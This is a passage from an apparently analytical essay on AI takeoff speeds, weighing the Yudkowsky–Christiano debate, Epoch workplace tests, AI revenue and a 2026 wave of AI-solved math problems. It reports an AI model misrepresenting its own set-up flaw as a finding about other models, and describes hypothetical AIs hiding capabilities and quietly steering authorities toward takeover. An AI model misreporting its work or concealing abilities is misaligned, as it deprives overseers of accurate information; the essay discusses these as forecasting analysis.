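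Several explanations for the slower passage have some support. One is that language models learn by imitating human writing. Developers can collect a huge amount of ordinary human text from the internet, which quickly takes a model to roughly ordinary ability. Examples of brilliant work are much rarer, so further progress requires more effort. If this is right, the human range looks wide because of the data available, and a different kind of AI might still cross it quickly. But progress hasn't clearly slowed since models reached ordinary ability, which counts against this explanation. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress has been faster since September 2024 than before.

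Another explanation is that current models make up for limited intelligence with enormous knowledge. They have seen far more text than anyone could read, but they need many more examples than a person does to learn something new. A person who plays a thousand games of chess or Go improves much more than an AI that plays the same number. That comparison isn't quite fair, because game-playing networks are tiny compared with the human brain, and researchers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer games when they can easily generate their own. Still, if performance depends more on intelligence than on knowledge, AI that relies mainly on knowledge will move through the human range slowly.

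A simpler explanation is that AI doesn't have one position on the scale. It can be far ahead of Einstein in some respects and behind the village idiot in others, as in case C of the table. Tasks tend to be easier for AI when there is plenty of training data and answers are easy to check. Both are often true of mathematics, and two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, less than a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Someone who looked only at mathematics might conclude that Yudkowsky had been nearly right.

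Unevenness also differs from model to model, so it can't depend on compute alone. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two leading models from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering despite a lower overall score. Developers seem to have some control over which skills come first, perhaps through their choice of training data, so they may be able to narrow the spread by working on the skills that lag.

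### How far AI has come

Effective compute could in principle show where AI now stands relative to Davidson's gap, but estimates of it vary by about as much as the gap itself. Davidson's best guess puts the 20% mark at 10^32 FLOP in 2020 terms and the 100% mark at 10^36. Grok 4 was trained with 5×10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years from 2020 to 2025, the pace Davidson assumed for the period before investment in AI picks up, that counts as about 2×10^27, almost five OOMs below the 20% mark. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, in line with Ho's guess for recent progress, it counts as about 5×10^31, just short of the 20% mark.

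Testing AI on real work is more informative. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks like those its staff do, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much background as a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

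The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the tasks. The requirements the models met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a flaw in the set-up.

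The pattern resembles case C more than case B. The best models did well at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, but worse at work that required judgement. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic, it produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. But the same model usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch dropped basic charts from the test and now partly automates them in its daily work.

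Epoch's 11 tasks at one research organisation can't represent the whole economy, and they include no physical work and little contact with customers. Epoch's standards are also demanding. A firm that let an employee correct the model's mistakes could get useful work from it well before it met those standards alone. The test is therefore better evidence about the upper part of the window than about the point where AI first becomes valuable.

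In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick (2026) gives a more favourable assessment of the next Claude model, which he used before its release. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem. Most jobs also include work away from a computer, which his definition leaves out, so AI could meet the definition and still be some way from the end of Davidson's gap.

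In Hong's follow-up test of November 2026, no model met the employee standard on any task, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analysing a data centre, but not an employee's, so whether AI has reached human level at that task depends on which of the two is the standard.

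If the October and November scores are comparable, the best result rose by 17 points between the two rounds. Nobody knows how to convert those points into OOMs. The requirements that Fable 5.2 still fails are probably harder than the ones it newly meets, so the last 18 points could take considerably more effective compute than the previous 17.

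## Would weaker AI systems already have changed the economy?

A model that meets four-fifths of an employer's requirements can be worth paying for, even if someone has to correct its mistakes. If enough firms buy such models, much of the economic change from AI could come before it reaches human level in nearly all skills.

### Why a slightly worse version should come first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, makes the best-known case that weaker AI systems would change the economy before AGI. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. It would affect economic growth and military power almost as much as AGI would, so the economy should already be growing at an extraordinary rate when AGI arrives.

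Suppose a developer can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, $5 billion would probably have paid for an AI that could transform the economy and earn its owner enormous profits in the meantime, so investors would have funded that one first. The same reasoning applies to even weaker systems, down to products that barely cover their costs.

In a slow takeoff, AI changes the world sooner relative to AGI than in a fast one, because the upheaval starts years before AGI. When Yudkowsky debated Christiano on Discord in September 2021, he objected to describing this simply as AI changing the world sooner. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AGI itself to take longer, so they may well expect less change by any given year.

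One possible objection to Christiano's argument is that AGI can be copied. Once developers have one AGI, they can make many more at little cost, so the world might go from no artificial workers to millions almost overnight. AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied this way. When a company releases a better audio player, it can put a copy on every computer, but each copy only replaces a slightly worse player. People also switch gradually because they already have something that works. Cheap copying can only amplify a jump in quality that has some other cause. It would matter a great deal only if AGI appeared while all other software was still far behind.

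### Strength in numbers

Cheap copying may even help Christiano's case, because a developer that can afford to train a model can also afford to run a huge number of copies. Training takes roughly 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Generating one token takes about 2*N* FLOP. If training lasts *T* seconds, the same chips could afterwards generate about

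(6*ND* / *T*) / 2*N* = 3*D* / *T* tokens per second.

The size of the model cancels out. With 20 trillion training tokens and a 100-day run, the result is about seven million tokens a second, enough for 140,000 copies generating 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text and the copies also need computing power to read their inputs.

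In some fields, many mediocre AI systems working together might therefore be the first to compete with human experts. They could try thousands of solutions, check one another's work and break large problems into small ones. The economic effects would begin while a single copy was still clearly worse than a person. Reasoning models already do something similar when they use more computation on a hard question.

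Many copies of a weaker AI system can change the economy only where quantity can replace quality. If a thousand mediocre physicists can't do the work of one excellent physicist, the copies add little until each is good enough. The developer could then run 140,000 excellent AI physicists almost immediately, and the change would be more abrupt than if it could run only a few.

### When nearly as good is nearly useless

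Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AI systems will exist but doubts that they will matter much. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Few people would notice the rise from 5 to 15, which would lead only to a paper in a minor journal about a slightly better benchmark score. The rise from 66 to 200 would transform society, though the rate of progress is the same.

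Yudkowsky gives several historical examples. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was clearly a forerunner of AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other methods. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain structures as humans, but they haven't produced a tenth of our technology.

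Christiano answers that large jumps in usefulness tend to happen when few people were trying to improve it. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design machines, so small changes to their brains could bring huge gains in both. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to hire any salespeople. Its sales would rise sharply once it hired some, but few companies that care about profit would leave such an easy gain until last. AI developers do care about profit, so they should find the easy gains early. Christiano also thinks that progress in computer Go sped up when a large company took over from small teams, which can't happen again where many large companies already compete.

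Yudkowsky replies that inventors often succeed outside the areas where most of the money goes. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with total spending on improving transport. Billions of dollars invested in AI products won't prevent a jump if AGI comes from a method that almost nobody has funded.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AGI will come from the same line of work as today's products. So far, the evidence favours Christiano. The leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index are general systems that companies sell to millions of customers, and each replaces a slightly weaker one. A breakthrough elsewhere is still possible, but it would now have to overtake an industry that spends enormous sums on the mainstream approach.

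### Catastrophe before growth

Even useful systems might not change the economy if governments prevent people from using them. Yudkowsky has said, apparently in earnest, that AI may destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, since the car needs official approval and an AI that seizes power doesn't. He also argued that faster vaccine design doesn't help much if most of the delay comes from trials and approval, and that cheap robot builders are no use where the law forbids new houses.

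Christiano thinks there is plenty of room for improvement elsewhere, including in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thinks it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. Software may have even fewer barriers. Yudkowsky himself said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in AI income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as a programming assistant.

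A dangerous AI might also hide what it can do. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity, its best plan is to seem harmless for a year. During that year, its owners would earn less from it than they could, and the economy would grow less than its real abilities allowed. This scenario requires the AI to deceive its developers, who have strong commercial reasons to find out how capable it is.

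In 2021 Yudkowsky mainly expected world output to keep growing by about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. Christiano thought output would very likely grow by at least 10% in some year before any such disaster. Yudkowsky agreed that growth like this, if clearly caused by AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Nothing close to such growth has happened yet.

### The case against using GDP

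World output may be the wrong measure to watch even if Christiano is right about the value of weaker AI. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that what matters most is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI capabilities would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the two might depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays. There is therefore no reason to expect them at the same time.

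Kokotajlo thinks that the loss of control will probably come before AI speeds up world economic growth. To speed up growth across the world, AI has to be cheaper than human workers, and firms have to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors. An AI that advises a political faction could be worth using even if it cost a million dollars a day. An AI with harmful aims might only have to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring a small group of safety researchers, without taking power openly. That is probably much easier than transforming the economy. Rival governments could also keep their best systems secret, so very capable AI could exist without being for sale.

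Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and controlled the world's oceans, but global growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison, and Christiano objected to it. The conquests also took about two centuries and were obvious to the people they affected, so the example shows that output can be a poor warning sign but doesn't rule out other warning signs.

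New technology can reduce growth at first. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly reorganisation before they raised productivity. If AI follows this pattern, measured growth could be lowest when firms are doing the most to adopt it.

Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn, how varied the leading systems are, how worried people are, how many developers are close to the lead, and how strange the world has become. In one of his scenarios, weaker AI is already very profitable and there have been plenty of warnings, but factories and robots take years to build. Annual growth then jumps from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between,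 so the takeoff is fast when measured by output but slow by his definition.

In another scenario, a government gathers most of the country's computing power and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon overcomes its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output grows gradually even though people had little warning.

These scenarios weaken the link between GDP and danger more than they weaken the argument about predecessors. In the scenario with fast growth, weaker AI has changed a great deal before the end, much as Christiano expects, but official statistics don't yet show it. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano's main reason was that firms can develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product, so they would have months or years to profit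 from one system before a much better one existed.

### Crossing time against adoption lag

That answer depends on how long adoption takes compared with the crossing. Call the crossing time *T* and the adoption lag *L*. When AI reaches the end of the window, the economy is still using systems that became available *L* earlier. If effective compute grows steadily, those systems had covered this fraction of the window:

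1 − *L* / *T*.

If the lag is at least as long as the crossing, the fraction is zero, and firms are still using systems that predate it. The table below applies the formula to crossing times from the earlier conversion of OOMs into years.

| Crossing time | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (1 OOM at 1.7 a year) | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 months (2 OOMs at 1.7 a year) | 58% | 15% | 0% |
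| 2.4 years (4 OOMs at 1.7 a year) | 79% | 58% | 15% |
| 8 years (4 OOMs at 0.5 a year) | 94% | 88% | 75% |

With a window of four OOMs and a two-year lag, when AI reached the end of the window firms would be using systems from three-quarters of the way through it if effective compute grew by 0.5 OOMs a year, but only 15% of the way through at the current estimate of 1.7. Fast growth therefore weakens both replies to the argument for abruptness, because AI crosses the window sooner and weaker systems have less time to change the economy.

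Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024. Firms have to do a lot of tedious work to integrate an intermediate model. Before they finish, developers may release a model that can join the company like a remote employee. Firms would then miss much of the value of the intermediate models, and the economic impact could jump even though the models had improved steadily. Kokotajlo describes a comparable "sonic boom" in research tools. By the time one tool has raised growth, developers have built several better ones, at least one of which may be dangerous.

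But Christiano expects the lag to shrink as AI improves, because a more capable system needs less help to fit into a workplace. AI Impacts' example of the audio player suggests another reason it could shrink. A company may spend a year giving its first AI model access to its files and redesigning jobs around it, but it can often replace that model with a better one in a few days.

This makes weaker systems more important, but it doesn't necessarily make the change smoother. Once most large firms have done the preparation, a much better model could spread through the economy within weeks. Using abilities that the old model lacked would still require new ways of working, which would cause some delay. The lag also varies between users. AI developers can start using a new model before they release it, including for their own research, while a hospital may need years to adopt it.

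### What a fast-growing AI sector looks like in GDP

Even if firms adopted every system immediately, AI could grow very fast for years without much effect on total output. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and triples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

| Year | AI output | Rest of the economy | AI relative to the rest | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
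| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 0.3 | 102.9 | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 106.0 | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 109.2 | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 112.4 | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 115.8 | 21.0% | 16.2% |

AI output stays below 3% of the rest of the economy's output for the first three years and passes 20% in the fifth. During the first two years, total growth rises by just over half a percentage point, which an ordinary boom or a revision to the statistics could easily hide. Someone who looked only at GDP in year 2 might conclude that AI hardly mattered, although AI output had already grown ninefold.

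*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues against Christiano's doubling test that AI might have little visible effect on output until shortly before it became transformative. In his reply, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by that test at 40–50%, up from 30% when he wrote his 2018 essay. Most of the increase came from scenarios close to the boundary between fast and slow. He still gave less than a 10% chance to a sudden leap with almost nothing before it.

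Christiano also gave reasons why the real curve might rise earlier and less steeply than this kind of sum suggests. People and AI can do different parts of the same job, so they may produce more together than separately, which would make weak AI more valuable. Near the end, shortages of computers and other capital would slow growth, because doubling the number of AI workers wouldn't double output. Another commenter thought people would add very little once AI could do most of a job, in which case the simple sum would be roughly right.

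### The record to late 2026

AI revenue has grown much faster than in the example. Anthropic earned $787 million in the second quarter of 2025, $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that this was 1,127% more than a year earlier, which implies revenue of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

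Revenue growth has been uneven. Anthropic's revenue rose about 2.4-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026 but only about 1.5-fold between the second and third, when the company returned to an operating loss. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports 50% growth in the next quarter, followed by two months of almost no growth. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, which combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection based on recent usage.

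The Wall Street Journal's sources mostly blamed the slowdown on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. That model roughly ties with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but did much worse on Epoch's own work. Customers may care more about how a model does on such work, although price, marketing and many other things also affect sales. A leading benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a new model will earn more than the last.

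Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $118 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add $10 trillion a year, which is about $0.5 trillion for each 1% of cognitive tasks. At that rate, the two firms' revenue corresponds to about 0.2% of tasks.

Revenue understates how much AI is worth. Customers buy a product because they value it at more than its price, and competition between developers keeps prices down. Many people use chatbots for free. The revenue total also leaves out Google, Meta, Chinese developers and companies that run open models on their own computers. Davidson's figure describes what AI could do if firms used it wherever it was profitable, while revenue reflects only what they have bought so far.

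Revenue can also overstate the value of AI. Some customers are still experimenting and may never get their money's worth, and part of each developer's revenue pays for chips and electricity that other industries produced. Even if the true value were ten times the revenue, it would be about $1.2 trillion a year, which is just over 1% of world output and about an eighth of the value at Davidson's 20% mark.

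An effect of this size is hard to find in growth statistics. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that published estimates of AI's future impact on productivity differ by orders of magnitude. GDP can't yet settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky expected little visible growth before the end, and Christiano's scenario also produces very little while AI is only 0.1% of output.

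Revenue and investment are better tests, and Christiano's predictions have done better on both. In 2021 he predicted that AI would gradually become more valuable in many industries and investment would rise rapidly. He put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected the wider effort, including hardware, to reach trillions. According to AP, Anthropic alone has committed $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, although only $70 billion is due within a year. Large businesses have grown around systems that still fall short of human level in many skills, as his argument requires.

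Yudkowsky's view is compatible with much of this. He said in 2021 that within ten years there might be far better programming assistants, and even a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions, but he thought his view pretty much ruled out AI revenue in the trillions before AGI. He also declined to predict a smooth path for programming tools and said that neither stagnation nor a massive leap within two years should surprise him. The record doesn't refute his view, but he gets less credit for it than Christiano, who made a more specific forecast.

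Christiano was less accurate about the pace. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Five doublings would bring it to at most $320 million. If a tenth of Anthropic's revenue comes from programming, that alone is more than 20 times as much. Faster growth supports his claim that weaker systems are valuable, but it is also consistent with better models arriving before firms have made full use of the old ones.

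In his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano wrote that the biggest question was probably how much AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, he thought a slow takeoff by his test was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one counted speculative investment in AI. At the time, he put the total value of AGI as a technology in the low hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to Landymore.

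If the two firms' combined revenue tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in late 2028 and $10 trillion around the end of 2030. Weaker systems could earn $10 trillion only if AI remained short of human level in some important skills for about four more years. If AI reached human level in nearly all important skills by the end of 2028, the two firms' revenue would be only about 1% of world output, and most of AI's economic impact would probably be yet to come.

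## When does steady improvement produce sudden results?

AI's results can change suddenly while its ability rises steadily. The Epoch Capabilities Index has followed an almost straight line since September 2024. Yet in January 2026 AI was solving minor math problems that few people had tried, and by November a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Jumps like this can happen when every step of a task has to go right, when many problems are about equally hard, or when a small advantage compounds.

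### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, AI gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

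When the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, success on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. A test of single steps would show the same improvement as a rise from 99% to 99.9%, which is easy to overlook.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that small gains in accuracy on each step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. The researchers gave language models the plan and the knowledge for a long, simple task, so the models only had to carry it out. Larger models completed many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, but reasoning before each answer reduced this effect.

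The formula can make progress on long tasks look more abrupt than it is. For success to rise from 10% to 90%, the error rate per step has to fall about 22-fold, whether the task has a hundred steps or a thousand. If the error rate halves every four months, the rise takes about a year and a half in both cases, though it starts later for the longer task.

AI's error rate could fall suddenly if it learns to check its work. A model with a 1% error rate that learns to catch and correct nine in ten of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1%, although its first attempts are no better. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Liam Price did this checking by hand. He gave a chatbot's solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot, asked it to check the work, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. Automating this loop might turn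 a model that fails most long tasks into one that completes most of them.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about a similar effect. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, and then their scores rose sharply. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

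Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produced most of these jumps. The arithmetic test gave credit only when every digit was right, just as a task with many steps succeeds only when every step does. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

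Later work suggests that the metric is only part of the explanation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, most runs either learned the skill or failed to learn it, with few results in between. The chance of learning it rose gradually with model size. A developer that trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump in performance even though the chance of learning the skill had risen smoothly.

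Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that a finer measure often gives earlier warning. But a bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for its purposes, and usefulness to the bank does jump.

### Problems of similar difficulty

AI can also solve many problems at once if they are about equally hard. Suppose AI's ability rises by 14 points a year, the recent trend on Epoch's index, and there are 100 open problems. If their difficulty is spread evenly over 140 points, AI will solve ten a year for ten years. If 50 of them lie within a band of seven points, AI will solve those 50 in six months, even though its ability is growing no faster.

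AI may be especially likely to solve many open problems at about the same time, because people have already solved the easier ones. The remaining problems start at roughly the difficulty where the best human efforts stopped. An AI slightly worse than the best mathematicians finds almost nothing new, while one slightly better can work through problems that have accumulated over decades.

The essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that around Einstein's level, small gains in intelligence bring very large gains in what someone can achieve. In 1905, while working full-time in a patent office, Einstein explained Brownian motion, proposed that light comes in quanta and introduced special relativity, yet the essay claims that he was only a little better at reasoning than other leading physicists. One commenter offers a simpler explanation, that Einstein was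 slightly ahead of everyone else and so reached the undiscovered physics first. On that account, the jump comes wherever the human frontier is, and his success is almost no evidence of how much intelligence can achieve in absolute terms.

A model can also become able to solve several problems at once because they share a method. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer writes that he found one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that were "so different, they could not be farther apart". Some solutions also depend on others. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. A model that could prove everything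 except those two results would have failed on all three problems.

### Small advantages that compound

A small advantage in learning may grow over time. Gloor (*Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, 2019) imagines two children in fifth grade, one of whom scores 100% on tests and the other 95%. The first child is slightly more curious and productive, so she reads more books, chooses better ones and learns more from each. By the end of university she is an expert in several subjects, and the other student can't match her even in his own subject.

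Gloor imagines making many copies of himself at the age of 12 and giving them 1,000 years to study the internet. He doubts they would produce much of value, but thinks copies of his 19-year-old self might do very useful research, because they would be better at telling good ideas from bad and at dividing up the work. AI might cross a similar threshold and then improve rapidly by choosing what to learn. Gloor calls part of this highly speculative and accepts that the change between the two ages may be gradual.

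The size of the effect depends on how long the compounding lasts. If one learner's knowledge grows by 12% a year and another's by 10%, the first will know about twice as much after 40 years. After 1,000 years the ratio would be 67 million, which mainly shows that such growth rates can't last that long. AI could fit many rounds of learning into a short time, but only if it keeps learning from its own work and doesn't run out of useful things to learn.

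People who expect continuous progress can reply that an earlier, slightly worse system would also have been compounding its gains. If it had already been studying for months, the better system would have to overtake it, and observers would see the older system's progress first. This reply fails if there is a sharp threshold in learning ability, because a system just below the threshold would gain little from further study.

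Human examples are also weak evidence for such a threshold. One commenter on the Einstein essay suggests that evolution never shaped most people for abstract physics, so small differences between brains could produce large differences in that skill. But developers already train AI for abstract reasoning, which should leave fewer easy gains. Another commenter replies that someone could still surprise the world by tuning an ordinary AI for a task nobody had thought of.

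### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest case so far of a sudden change in what AI produces. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models hadn't made any new discoveries. In January 2026, six months after AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Epoch AI that models were still at about the level of contest problems.

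Much of the early progress came from the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. They vary widely in difficulty and importance. Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began listing them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine, he and other contributors changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, between five and six a month. Some of those solutions were years old but had gone unnoticed.

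At Christmas 2025, Price and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, thought that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January they had a new solution to problem 728, which is about when certain numbers are divisible by others.

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading mathematics journal "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from a model called Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

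On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of them concerns the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians already knew that these zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on its centre line. The October proof excluded the outer quarter of the strip. In reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Tim Santens said he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". Six weeks after the October proof, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026).

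### How much did discovery speed up?

Individual results attract attention whether or not the overall pace has changed. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do, published *How much has discovery accelerated?*, which looks for changes in the rate of discovery since about January 2026. For mathematics, it uses several lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up before the recent progress. One is Ben Green's list of 100 problems. Mathematicians resolved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year.

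AI helped solve three problems from these lists in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, to which Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample. Problems on a list of 78 in computational geometry were recently being solved more slowly than before. METR concluded that discovery in mathematics had "accelerated somewhat" and that the evidence from the lists was weak. The number of new combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value.

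djbinder's count from early December had a very different result. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, took the 100 most-discussed and recorded when mathematicians or AI resolved any of them. In the six months before the count, 32 were resolved, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

AI and mathematicians achieved in half a year what had previously taken more than 34 years. That is far more than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts treats as a large and rare discontinuity. It isn't a discontinuity in the strict sense, since the 32 results didn't come from a single advance. The rate also can't last, because the list of problems is fixed. With 32 resolved recently and at least four earlier, no more than 64 remain, and at 64 a year they would run out within a year.

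The two counts probably differ mostly because of their dates. METR's data end in early or mid-August, before OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. METR's cautious reading was reasonable at the time but out of date eight weeks later. Someone who watched only the number of solved problems would have had little warning.

Nobody can fill a list based on mentions with problems that AI happened to solve. The list may still exaggerate the change for mathematics as a whole, because famous problems attract the most attempts. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by asking language models to compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release contains apparent proofs for 90 of these 500 problems. Two quite different rankings therefore suggest that the wave included many important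 problems.

Counterexamples, which a machine might find through persistence alone, were also a minority of the results. djbinder finds that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, they made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, they made up 21%.

### Better models or more attempts?

Several things changed at once in 2026, and we can't tell from the number of solved problems alone which mattered most. Four sets of attempts give some idea. Quanta Magazine reports the two by Google DeepMind. For August, *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, repeats a rumour that OpenAI tried something like 500 problems to get its ten results. Leech and colleagues give the October figures.

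| Date (2026) | Developer | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| August | OpenAI | about 500 (rumour) | 10 | 2% |
| October | OpenAI | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |

Between May and October, the number of solved problems rose 41-fold. The number of attempts rose 11-fold and the success rate less than fourfold, so most of the increase came from trying more problems. OpenAI counts only 63% of the October total of 372 as fully solved. On that stricter measure, the October success rate was about 5.9%, a little over twice the rate in May.

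These figures probably understate how much the models improved. DeepMind's problems in May all came from Erdős, while OpenAI's list in October covered major problems from most areas of mathematics. If the later problems were harder, even the same success rate would indicate a better model. The two companies also used different methods, which makes their results harder to compare.

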